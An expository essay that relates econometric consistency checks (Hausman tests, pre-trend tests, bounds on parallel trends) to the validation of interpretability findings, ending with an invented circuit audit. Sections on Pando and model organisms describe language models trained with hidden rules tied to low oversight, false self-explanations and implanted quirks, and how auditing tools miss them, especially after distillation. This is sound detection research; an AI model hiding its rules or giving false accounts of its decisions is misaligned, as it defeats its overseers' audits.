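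Many applied economists read a pass as some evidence that the instruments are valid. Parente and Santos Silva (2012), in *A cautionary note on tests of overidentifying restrictions*, argue that the test gives little information about validity. It checks whether the instruments cohere, meaning that they all estimate the same number, which may not be the effect the economist wants. This seems right as a general warning, but the strength of the evidence from a pass depends on the pair of instruments. If the law and the college were both biased, it would be for different reasons, so they would give the same wrong estimate only by coincidence. A pass is weaker evidence for the college and the city, because there is an obvious reason they might both be wrong in the same way.

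A failure also doesn't prove that an instrument is invalid. The law affects people who would otherwise have left school early, while a nearby college affects people who were thinking about a degree. If a year of school is worth more to one group than to the other, two valid instruments will give different estimates, each correct for its own group.

### Comparing a precise estimate with a safer one

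In *Specification Tests in Econometrics*, Hausman (1978) proposed a test that compares two estimators, or ways of calculating an estimate. The first is the most precise available if a doubtful assumption holds, but is biased if it doesn't. The second is less precise but right in large samples either way. To estimate the effect of schooling on wages, the first could be ordinary regression, which assumes that schooling is unrelated to ability and other unrecorded causes of wages, and the second could use an instrument.

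To test the difference, the economist needs its variance. The two estimates come from the same data, so their errors are correlated, but Hausman showed that the answer is simple when the assumption holds:

*variance of the difference = variance of the safer estimate − variance of the precise estimate*

This is because the precise estimate can't be correlated with the difference. If it were, adding or subtracting a little of the difference would cancel some of the estimate's error and make it more precise, which is impossible because it was already as precise as an estimate can be.

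Suppose regression gives an estimate of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.01, and the instrument gives 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02. The variance of the difference is 0.0004 − 0.0001 = 0.0003, so its standard error is 0.017. The difference of 0.03 is 1.7 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so regression passes the test. With four times as much data and the same two estimates, the difference would be 3.5 standard errors and regression would fail.

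All of this assumes that the instrument behind the safer estimate is valid. If regression and an invalid instrument both give 0.10, regression passes the test even if both are wrong. If regression correctly gives 0.05 and the instrument gives 0.10, regression will fail the test in a large enough sample, and an economist who trusts the instrument will reject the correct estimate.

Hausman applied the method to a common model of wages that uses repeated observations of the same workers. The model assumes that a worker's unrecorded traits are unrelated to the recorded ones. He compared it with an estimator that doesn't need this assumption and found evidence that the assumption was false. The test can therefore catch mistakes in models that economists use.

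The test can also miss large differences. Hausman warned that a pass provides little information if the test would probably have missed a difference big enough to matter. In *Increasing the Power of Specification Tests*, Woutersen and Hausman (2018) simulated data with a true effect of 1 and a valid instrument. Their formulas imply that regression overstates the effect by 40% in one version of the simulation and by 80% in the other. The table gives the share of samples in which the test detected the difference.

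| People in the sample | Regression 40% too high | Regression 80% too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 8.5% | 12.8% |
| 400 | 11.5% | 18.9% |
| 800 | 17.2% | 31.7% |

A correct regression would fail the test 5% of the time. If we start out 50% confident that the regression is right rather than 80% too high, a pass with 800 people raises that confidence only to 58%, while a failure lowers it to 14%. Woutersen and Hausman's improved test, which estimates the noise more tightly when the assumption is false, does much better but still catches the larger error only 58.7% of the time with 800 people.

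### Placebo outcomes and earlier trends

Many studies of policies have no instrument and compare places instead. In 2014 some US states expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and others did not. Suppose (with invented numbers) that coverage rose from 70% to 80% in the expanding states and from 72% to 76% in the others. The difference-in-differences estimate is

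*(80 − 70) − (76 − 72) = 6 percentage points*

The estimate is right if coverage in the expanding states would also have risen by 4 points without the policy. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. It concerns something that didn't happen, so no data can confirm it.

One indirect test, similar to a null baseline, repeats the calculation on a placebo outcome, which the policy couldn't have changed. Nearly everyone in the US over 65 already had Medicare, a different public programme, so if the test found a large effect on their coverage, something other than the Medicaid expansion would have to explain it. But finding no effect would be weak evidence, because coverage can hardly rise when nearly everyone already has it. A placebo outcome is most useful when the suspected bias would affect it as much as the real outcome. For an economist who worries that the expanding states had faster-growing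 economies, a better choice would be an outcome such as car sales, which depend on the economy and hardly at all on Medicaid.

The more common test uses data from the years before the policy. If the gap between the two groups of states was already changing, it probably would have kept changing even without the policy. Researchers usually plot the gap for each year, with confidence intervals, and check that the gap in each earlier year doesn't differ significantly from the gap in the last year before the policy.

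In *Pre-test with Caution*, Roth (2022) found 70 papers with event-study plots in three leading journals between 2014 and mid-2018. Only 12 had the data and other details he needed for a closer analysis. Of these, one reported a joint test of all the years before treatment, and none discussed how large a trend before treatment its data could rule out.

For each paper, Roth calculated how steep a steady trend would have to be for the test to detect it half the time, and how much bias that trend would cause. In the worst case, the bias was larger than the paper's estimated effect, and a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

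A simple example shows why the test does so badly. Suppose the policy has no effect, but the gap grows by 2 points every year. Compared with the last year before the policy, the gap is 2 points lower one year earlier and 2 points higher one year later. If both figures have a standard error of about 1, the test finds a significant difference before the policy half the time. For the same reason, the study finds a significant "effect" after the policy half the time, ten times as often as a 5% test should. Passing the test in this example would raise belief from 50% to 66%, as in the 50% row of the earlier table on checks.

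Selecting the studies that pass makes the bias worse. Both figures use the last year before the policy as their reference point. Suppose that, by chance, the data for that year understate the gap by 1 point. The earlier difference shrinks from 2 points to 1, so the study is more likely to pass, while the apparent effect grows from 2 points to 3. If the noise is independent and equally large in every year, the average bias is

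| Samples | Average bias |
| --- | --- |
| All | 2.0 points |
| Those that pass | 2.4 points |
| Those that fail | 1.6 points |

In most of the papers Roth analysed, the bias was also larger when the analysis had passed the test. The bias in the estimated effect for the first period after the policy could be more than twice as large.

A large earlier trend is still a good reason to doubt a study, and Roth doesn't conclude that journals should ignore one. The test removes some badly biased studies, but it can also add bias among those that pass. In his model of publication, it can therefore reduce or increase the bias of what gets published, depending on which effect is stronger. His sample contained only published papers, which may have passed partly because their tests were weak. His main calculations also assume a steady trend. The test will do worse if the gap grows faster over time, because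 most of the growth then comes after the policy, and better if the growth is slowing.

### Bounds on how badly an assumption fails

A pass or a failure treats parallel trends as true or false. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, instead ask how large the violation could be, using the earlier years as a guide. Rambachan and Roth described the idea in an earlier version as a formal statement of the reasoning behind tests of earlier trends. In one form of the method, the researcher assumes that

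*largest yearly violation after the policy ≤ M × largest yearly violation before it*

and reports every effect that is compatible with the data for a given *M*.

In the invented Medicaid example, the estimate was 6 points. Suppose that, before the policy, the gap between the two groups of states never changed by more than 1.5 points in a year. Ignoring sampling error, the effect in the first year is then

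*6 ± 1.5 × M*

The effect lies between 4.5 and 7.5 points with *M* = 1 and between 3 and 9 with *M* = 2. It could be zero only if *M* is at least 4. Violations can add up, so the range for the second year is twice as wide. A researcher who thinks the earlier trend would have continued can use another form of the method, which extends the trend in a straight line but lets it bend by a limited amount.

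Mendez (2026), in *How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?*, applied the method to real data on the Medicaid expansion and estimated that it raised coverage by 6.18 percentage points. With sampling error included, the data stopped supporting the conclusion that coverage rose once *M* reached a value between 1.5 and 2. Rejecting that conclusion therefore requires arguing that, for reasons other than the expansion, the states diverged considerably more after 2014 than they ever had before.

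This is more informative than a pass. Noisy data make the usual test easier to pass, which is one of its worst features, but here they widen the bounds. The researcher still has to choose *M* and can't confirm the choice from the earlier years. For example, a recession that hit one group of states in the same year as the policy could cause a violation many times larger than any before it.

Kwon and Roth (2024), in *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends*, replace the limit on violations with probabilities. The researcher states how likely violations of different sizes are before and after the policy, then updates these beliefs with data from before the policy. This gives a range of probable effects instead of a worst case, but it depends on a more detailed assumption.

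### Checking the methods against an experiment

Economists sometimes have a right answer to compare with. In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work programme randomly assigned disadvantaged workers either to receive jobs and training or to a control group that did not. In the experiment, the programme raised earnings by about $900 a year, according to a summary by Imbens and Xu. In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, LaLonde (1986) asked whether an economist could have found this without the experiment. He replaced the control group with people from two national surveys and applied the usual econometric methods.

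Many of the nonexperimental estimates did not match the experimental result. The survey respondents were mostly much better off than the trainees, and adjusting for recorded differences didn't reliably correct for this. LaLonde also found that some estimates passed the usual specification tests but were still far from the experimental result, so his paper is a test of consistency checks as well as of estimation methods.

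James Heckman and Joseph Hotz disputed this in 1989. They reanalysed data from the same programme and reported that simple specification tests, including tests on earnings before the programme, would have ruled out the estimators whose results differed from the experiment's. This is encouraging, but it comes from one programme, and they already knew the experimental result.

A second dispute concerned a newer method, the propensity score, which estimates a person's probability of joining the programme from recorded characteristics. In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba used these scores to find survey respondents who resembled the trainees. They studied a subset of the men with more information about past earnings, and their estimate came close to the experimental result. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd replied in 2005 that this success depended heavily on that subset and on the variables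 in the score. Dehejia answered that researchers should choose the variables separately for each sample.

The subset has its own experimental benchmark, $1,794. In *Covariates in Difference-in-Differences*, a teaching replication, difference-in-differences with unadjusted survey respondents as the comparison group gives $3,621, about twice the benchmark.

Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reviewed four decades of this work and reanalysed the data. They conclude that methods without an experiment can sometimes reproduce the results of one. An important condition is overlap, meaning that the comparison group contains people similar to the trainees. Where overlap is good, they find that modern methods give similar estimates. But they don't treat that agreement as proof that the estimates capture the causal effect, because all the methods assume that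 no unrecorded difference affects both earnings and who joins the programme. They recommend probing this assumption with placebo tests. Earnings before the programme are a natural placebo outcome, since the programme can't have changed them.

### One dataset and 146 teams

The tests described so far take the dataset and the analyst's other choices as given. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Portner and McCarthy, 2025) reports a study in which 146 research teams each estimated the effect of the same policy from the same data three times, with less freedom each time.

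| What the organisers fixed | Interquartile range of the estimates | Interquartile range of the sample sizes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data and question | 3.1 percentage points | 295,187 |
| Research design as well | 4.0 percentage points | 29,144 |
| Cleaned data as well | 2.4 percentage points | About 0 |

Prescribing the research design did not bring the estimates closer together, which Huntington-Klein and colleagues attribute largely to teams that didn't follow the design exactly. Also giving every team the same cleaned data did narrow the range, but more than half of the original spread remained. Most papers include little detail about data-cleaning choices, such as which people to drop and how to define a variable, and a reader who checks only the statistical method would overlook them.

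A smaller project had already pointed to the same problem. In Huntington-Klein (2021), seven researchers tried to replicate each of two published results. No two researchers reported the same sample size, and the estimates varied three to four times as much as their standard errors implied. Standard errors measure how much an estimate would vary across samples of people, and they exclude the variation that comes from different economists doing the analysis.

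The same is true of a circuit that a researcher bootstraps over prompts. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, the sample of prompts mattered least of the seven choices. Asking several teams to analyse one network independently would also include choices that no one thought to list.

### When the subject can be rerun

A researcher can run a neural network on the same prompt with and without a change and compare the results, but an economist never sees the same state in the same year with and without a policy. The researcher therefore doesn't need to assume parallel trends to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. Low statistical power is also easier to fix, since researchers can usually write more prompts, while the US has only 50 states.

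Validity is still a problem, though. Suppose a researcher replaces the activation along a direction that supposedly encodes grammatical number, and the verb changes. The experiment measures the effect of the replacement, which is the effect of *number* only if the replacement altered nothing else that influences the verb. An instrument has to meet the same requirement. The map that seemed to make verbs depend on "man" and "woman" failed this requirement because the replacement also changed the activation that controls the verb.

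An overidentification test can help here. The researcher changes the supposed number variable in two ways, for instance by patching and with a steering vector, and calculates for each

*effect = change in the verb preference / change in the number variable*

If patching raises the variable by 2 and the preference by 3, the estimated effect is 1.5 per unit. If the steering vector also raises the variable by 2 but raises the preference by only 1, the estimate is 0.5. The estimates differ, so either at least one intervention influences the verb by another route, or the variable isn't what the verb depends on. The two interventions should change the variable by similar amounts, because networks are not linear and a large change may have a different effect per unit than a small one. Agreement would be more convincing if the interventions came from different prompts and different methods, since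 two built from the same pairs of sentences could have the same side effects.

Hausman's comparison carries over very well to gradient estimates of patching effects. Exact patching gives the effect of a given replacement correctly by definition, so it is the kind of safe estimator that economists can only hope to have. Marks and colleagues checked their gradient estimates against it. However, exact patching is not a safe estimator of how the network works in ordinary runs, so agreement with it doesn't show whether the gradient estimates are right about those runs.

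The selection effect Roth describes can arise in any field. If researchers publish only circuits that pass a stability check, and the noise that helps a circuit pass also inflates its faithfulness score, the published scores will be too high. Measuring faithfulness on new prompts not used in the stability check removes this bias. Economists studying a past policy lack this remedy because they can't collect new data from the years before it.

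Researchers could replace some pass-or-fail claims about transfer with bounds. Suppose a steering vector has average effects of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3 on three types of prompt, so the largest gap between types is 0.5 and the overall average is about 2.03. If the effect on a new type differs from that average by at most *M* × 0.5, it stays positive as long as *M* is below about 4. Readers can then judge whether the effect is likely to stay within that limit. It may for a slightly different style of question, but the original three types are a poor guide to a jailbreak designed to defeat the steering.

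Economists also know what their variables are. Wages and years of schooling exist even if an instrument is doubtful, and LaLonde could compare every method's estimate with a single dollar figure. A researcher who changes a latent can measure the effect just as exactly, but the network may have no variable that corresponds to the latent, and different mechanisms could produce the same effect.

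## Testing the checks on known mechanisms and combining them in one audit

Biologists could score tree-building methods on the T7 viruses, and economists could score estimators against LaLonde's experimental benchmark, because the right answer was known. Interpretability researchers can also know the right answer if they build a network around a planted mechanism. They mostly use such networks to compare methods, but they can also use them to test how far to trust a consistency check.

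1. Build many networks with planted mechanisms, and decide how close an analysis must come to count as right. For a circuit, the rule might be that it contains at least 90% of the planted components and that at most 10% of its components are extras.
2. Collect right and wrong analyses of these networks.
3. Run the check on all of them.
4. Divide the share of right analyses that pass by the share of wrong ones that pass, which gives the likelihood ratio.

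Suppose that 38 of 40 right analyses pass a check and 10 of 40 wrong ones do. A right analysis is then 0.95/0.25 = 3.8 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. With only 40 wrong analyses, their true pass rate could be from about 13% to 41%, so the ratio could be from about 2.3 to 7.5. The test on toy data, where decoder similarity was lowest at the true L0, is a small example of this kind of calibration.

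The wrong analyses used to test a check should contain mistakes that discovery methods actually make, because these are more informative than random errors. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of equally many connections, and every circuit beat all 100. This shows that the circuits are better than random, but it can't separate the good circuits from the bad ones because they all passed. Geng tested the faithfulness test on realistic mistakes, using networks with known circuits. Based on how often the test misranked circuits, and ignoring ties, the odds that the higher-scoring circuit was the better one were between 3.1 to 1 and 6.6 to 1, depending on the discovery method, so a higher score is useful but far from conclusive evidence.

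### Compiled and specially trained networks

The most direct way to plant a mechanism is to write the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. One program computes, at each token, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a c x", an MLP marks the tokens 1, 0, 0, 1, and an attention head then averages the marks so far to get 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled model also has an attention layer and an MLP that do nothing, so an analysis that gives either of them a role is wrong.

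Writing enough programs used to take a lot of work. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collected 121, but GPT-4-turbo wrote only 57 of 101 test programs correctly, and people had to write the rest. Current models should make this much easier.

A bigger problem is that compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. They assigned each step of the algorithm to a component of the network. During training, they ran the step-swapping comparison from causal abstraction and penalised any difference between the outputs.

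A spare component that training never intervenes on can still help compute the output, so Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty. They swapped the activations of spare components too, and penalised any change in the output. Some spare components had large effects without this penalty. Adding it clearly separated the effects of circuit and spare components, and the weights still looked much like those of ordinarily trained networks.

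Gupta and colleagues note that even the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate, because setting spare components to zero changed the output. A spare component may add a constant that the network relies on. Swapping the constant between inputs has no effect because it is the same for every input, but zeroing removes it. Many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test anyway.

How Gupta and colleagues planted the circuits may also have affected their comparison of discovery methods. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns what to keep from gradients. An earlier comparison on circuits that people had found by hand had not shown either method to be better. But the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because the networks were trained until every swap gave the right answer, and this may be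 why gradient methods did badly. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such small networks will also fail on large language models, but this doesn't follow if the unusual training caused the failure.

### Seed stability in a protein model

Sometimes researchers have independent labels for what a network might represent, even though nobody planted a mechanism in it. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) used labels from biology to test seed stability. Boltz-1 predicts the shapes of proteins, and biologists have already annotated many proteins with features such as zinc-binding sites.

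For each of 35 concepts in each of 21 layers, they picked the latent that best matched the concept by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. They measured stability as the latent's average cosine similarity with its counterparts in two other runs. The correlation between stability and F1 was 0.51. Much of this correlation came from differences between kinds of concept. Latents for single amino acids were accurate and stable, while latents for the functions of protein sites were neither. Within each kind, the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19.

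Stability was still useful as a filter. Among 4,881 fairly rare latents, those with a stability of at least 0.5 were 1.97 times as likely to match a known concept as the whole group. For each of 141 latents, Jedryszek and Crook then showed a language model four protein fragments that activated the latent and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Seventeen of the 141 latents passed this test.

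They compared stability with residue precision, a simpler score that requires only one SAE. Residue precision is the share of a latent's activating positions that contain the most common amino acid at those positions.

| Filter | Latents selected | Selected latents that pass | Other latents that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stability of at least 0.5 | 17 | 53% | 6.5% |
| Residue precision of at least 0.5 | 25 | 56% | 2.6% |

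Training two extra SAEs therefore did not improve on the simpler score. Jedryszek and Crook chose that score after seeing that it predicted success on these same latents, so it may predict less well on new ones.

The language model's judgments are also a doubtful standard for testing the checks. A rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted was slightly more accurate than the language model, and it passed 16 of the same 17 latents. The test mostly measures whether a latent tracks one amino acid, which is also what residue precision measures. Stability would have discarded five latents that the annotations supported and that are the kind a biologist would most want to find: all four for zinc-binding sites and one for a three-letter motif in certain enzymes.

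### Planted rules and held-out predictions

*Pando* tests whether looking inside a model helps predict what it will do. Its 720 models are versions of Gemma 2 2B, each trained to answer yes or no according to a hidden decision tree. Each input has ten fields, and the tree uses one to four of them. For example, a model might answer yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models also learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and some give no explanation.

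A language model sees ten inputs with their answers, plus the output of one interpretability tool, and writes a rule. Another language model applies the rule to 90 new inputs. In the baseline, the first model sees only the ten examples. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with a margin of error of about two points.

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
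| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP, a variant of gradient attribution | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The logit lens decodes an intermediate activation as if it were the model's final one. Only the two gradient methods reliably beat the baseline. The other tools mostly detected which fields were in the prompt. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained 55.5% of the variance in RelP's scores and 19% in the gradient scores, but at most 2.3% in the SAE and logit-lens scores tested. So an SAE's descriptions could be accurate and stable but reveal nothing about the decision.

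The gain from gradients is also less impressive because a baseline with no tool and no language model scored about the same. The baseline takes a majority vote among decision trees that fit the ten examples, and it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three settings. Knowing the rule's form therefore helped about as much as looking inside the model with plain gradients. RelP did slightly better than the vote in all three settings.

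*Pando* scores methods, not consistency checks, but its models could be used to score both. A researcher could rerun each tool with new examples and count how often the fields it names in every run are correct.

### The same behaviour planted in different ways

A pass rate measured on planted mechanisms is only useful if it carries over to other networks. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) give strong reasons to doubt that it does. They studied model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have some odd behaviour. Theirs were small language models that treated false claims about baking cakes as true, favoured Italian food in their answers, or brought up submarines in military contexts. The researchers trained each behaviour in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often.

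Their tools included activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles' success varied widely with the training method, and the best method for one behaviour was often not the best for another. Replacing the training data with synthetic data made the submarine models harder to interpret. Mixing in unrelated data, which should make a behaviour harder to find, lowered the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

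The largest drop came from distillation, in which a fresh model learns the behaviour from another model's outputs. The oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the oracle never reports one that isn't there. If the oracle finds nothing, the auditor's estimate should fall to 37% at the original models' success rate, but only to 46% at the distilled models' rate.

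Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake models. A benchmark could therefore give consistent results across seeds but different results with another training method, much as circuits can change when the analyst changes other settings. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing on models made in several ways and matching those models on how often they show the behaviour. Their models had only about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the size of the effect may differ in other models. Distilled models can't be used to score circuits, because distillation copies the behaviour and leaves the mechanism unknown.

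### Published explanations as an answer key

Circuits that experts have already explained can also serve as known mechanisms. *MechRL* (2026) counts recovering published components as evidence that a circuit is genuine, because researchers found those components independently of its scoring system. But those researchers also relied largely on interventions, so their findings and *MechRL*'s scores could share an error.

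Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested this answer key in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that ran experiments on the components of six published circuits and described what each one did. Another language model compared the descriptions with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but the scoring had three problems.

Some published descriptions were doubtful. Researchers had called one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly rejected the label would have lost marks.

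The scoring also did not account for how the agent reached its answer. The agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, yet scored about the same as a system that received a fixed set of results and answered at once.

Finally, Claude could recall at least one of the answers without running any experiments. When asked about the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, it listed the individual heads and their roles. To test whether the agent was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy barely changed until the scrambled share exceeded 70%, then fell substantially. Memory therefore doesn't fully explain the agent's accuracy, but the result at lower noise fits either memory or an ability to reach the right answer despite the noise. The published answers are more likely to be in the training data of newer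 models.

Haklay and colleagues also propose a consistency check that needs no published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They measured this change for every pair of heads and tested whether heads the agent had grouped together were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. The experts' groups scored better than random groups on all five tasks. Groups that scored well also tended to match the experts' groups, except in the Pythia-160M circuit. That circuit contains the doubtful previous-token head, so the mismatch could come from an error in either the check or the published answers.

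### A worked audit

This audit is invented, except for the published work it cites. A team has trained a transcoder on each layer of a 12-layer language model and claims to have found "the circuit for subject-verb agreement", a set of 40 latents. An auditor examines the claim using the five-step protocol that Barez and colleagues recommend: define the scope, choose baselines, apply the method with varied seeds and settings, evaluate five dimensions, and report the results for all five, including the failures.

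**The claim.** *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* asks for claims that a test could prove wrong, with clear criteria for success and failure. "The circuit for subject-verb agreement" doesn't qualify, so the auditor narrows it to sentences like "The keys to the cabinet" and defines

*recovery = (preference after the swap − original preference) / (preference on the other sentence − original preference)*

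Here the swap gives the 40 latents their values from "The key to the cabinet", and scores outside 0 to 1 count as 0 or 1. The claim is that average recovery is at least 0.80. Before testing, the auditor writes down three results that would refute the team's account:

- Recovery on new prompts is clearly below 0.80.
- The same search finds an equally good circuit when the singular and plural labels are shuffled.
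- Moving the latents' values into an unrelated sentence changes the verb no more often than a control does.

The auditor first compares the variance each layer's transcoder leaves unexplained, which takes minutes. The transcoder for layer 6 leaves 31% unexplained, compared with 8% to 10% in the neighbouring layers. Retraining it with a weaker sparsity penalty lowers this to 9%, so the fault was in the transcoder. The team reruns its search and gets a new circuit of 40 latents. According to the team's records, this is the 20th version, and the earlier ones had different sizes and settings.

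The auditor then reruns the search on 20 resampled sets of sentence templates. The average Jaccard index is 0.68, above the cut-off of 0.60 chosen in advance. The auditor also runs the search with shuffled labels. Because there are 20 versions, the 5% threshold for a p-value becomes 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which requires at least 399 shuffles. None of the 399 shuffled searches finds a circuit with a recovery above 0.46, so the original circuit just meets the threshold.

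**Recovery, with freedom to stop.** The team wants to publish whichever version does best, so the auditor runs all 20 on the same new pairs of sentences. The auditor also wants to look at the results along the way and stop once they are clear. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow this, because each look is another chance for a lucky result. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides intervals that do. After *n* pairs, the margin on either side of the average is

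*√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)*

The values of *δₙ* for all possible *n* add up to *δ*, the total chance of error. The auditor uses 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for *δ* to allow for the 20 versions. The best version's average recovery stays at 0.87, and its lower limits are

| Pairs | One planned test of one version | Free stopping, one version | Free stopping, 20 versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
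| 1,000 | 0.827 | 0.775 | 0.768 |
| 2,000 | 0.840 | 0.800 | 0.795 |
| 3,000 | 0.845 | 0.812 | 0.808 |

An ordinary interval would have supported the claim after 1,000 pairs, but with both corrections it takes 3,000. Allowing for 20 versions widens the margin only slightly, because the margin depends on the logarithm of *δ*. The team wouldn't have needed this correction if it had chosen one version beforehand and tested only that one on the new sentences.

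Asiaee's better method often needs far fewer prompts. To test whether the true average could be as low as 0.80, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that scores will be higher. After each score, the gambler's money is multiplied by

*1 + bet × (score − 0.80)*

If the true average is 0.80, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 400 units is at most 1/400, or 0.0025. If every score were exactly 0.87 and the gambler always made the largest bet that Asiaee allows, 0.5, the money would grow by 3.5% with each pair and pass 400 units after 175 pairs. Reaching 400 would take longer in practice, because real scores vary and the method has to learn how much to bet. In Asiaee's experiments on a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small, the method needed 102 prompts to establish a recovery of at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method.

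Either method establishes only the average score for the chosen kind of intervention. One of Asiaee's compressed image classifiers agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates circuits in six ways because the ranking of methods on a single faithfulness score can reverse depending on what replaces the missing activations. The auditor therefore removes the circuit in two ways. Replacing the latents' values with averages removes 76% of the verb preference, and replacing them with values from random sentences removes 71%.

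For the transfer test, the auditor moves the latents' values from "The keys to the cabinet" into "The report on the table". The verb changes in 81% of 500 such cases, compared with 3% when the source sentence is also singular. In sentences with a relative clause, such as "The report that the guard lost", it changes in only 34%. The results support the narrow claim but not the team's original claim about subject-verb agreement in general.

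**Checks that share an error.** The reruns and the shuffled searches both depend on gradient estimates, and recovery and removal both depend on the same transcoders, so the checks in each pair can share an error. The auditor therefore doesn't multiply the five likelihood ratios. Instead, the auditor collects 100 right and 100 wrong analyses of small networks with planted agreement circuits. The networks are trained in four ways, with 25 right and 25 wrong analyses for each. The wrong analyses are errors that the search produced.

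| Checks | Right analyses that pass | Wrong analyses that pass | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reruns and shuffled labels | 88 | 44 | 2 |
| Recovery and removal | 84 | 28 | 3 |
| Transfer | 78 | 13 | 6 |
| All five | 60 | 5 | 12 |

Multiplying the ratios for the three groups would give 36, three times the ratio that the auditor finds for all five checks. Some wrong analyses evidently contain an error that lets them pass all three groups of checks.

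The search found the right circuit in about a fifth of the planted networks, so the auditor starts with a 20% probability that the analysis is right, or odds of 1 to 4. A ratio of 12 raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. But four of the five wrong analyses that passed came from the networks whose training was most like that of an ordinary language model. In those networks, 15 of the 25 right analyses and 4 of the 25 wrong ones passed, a ratio of 3.75, which would raise the probability only to 48%. Twenty-five is a small sample, and the auditor has no good way to decide which networks the real model resembles, so the report gives both figures.

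**The verdict.** Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds for their five dimensions may be arbitrary and need calibration, which is what the planted networks are for. Two of the dimensions still need figures. For attribution faithfulness, the auditor compares the gradient estimates with the exact effects of single latents and finds a correlation of 0.81. For completeness, the auditor counts the sentences on which the swap has a clear effect, which is 93% of them. Most of the exceptions have subjects like "team", which can take either verb form. The auditor did not test human interpretability, the last of the five, and says so:

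> When a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb, swapping these 40 latents moves the model's verb preference, on average, at least 80% of the way to its value for the opposite grammatical number (95% confidence, 3,000 pairs of sentences, 20 versions tried). The latents account for much less of the subject-verb agreement across relative clauses. Even for prepositional phrases, the chance that they are nearly the whole mechanism is 48% or 75%, depending on which planted networks the model resembles. The swap often fails for subjects like "team". The audit did not cover other languages, other models, or whether the circuit helps people predict what the model will do.
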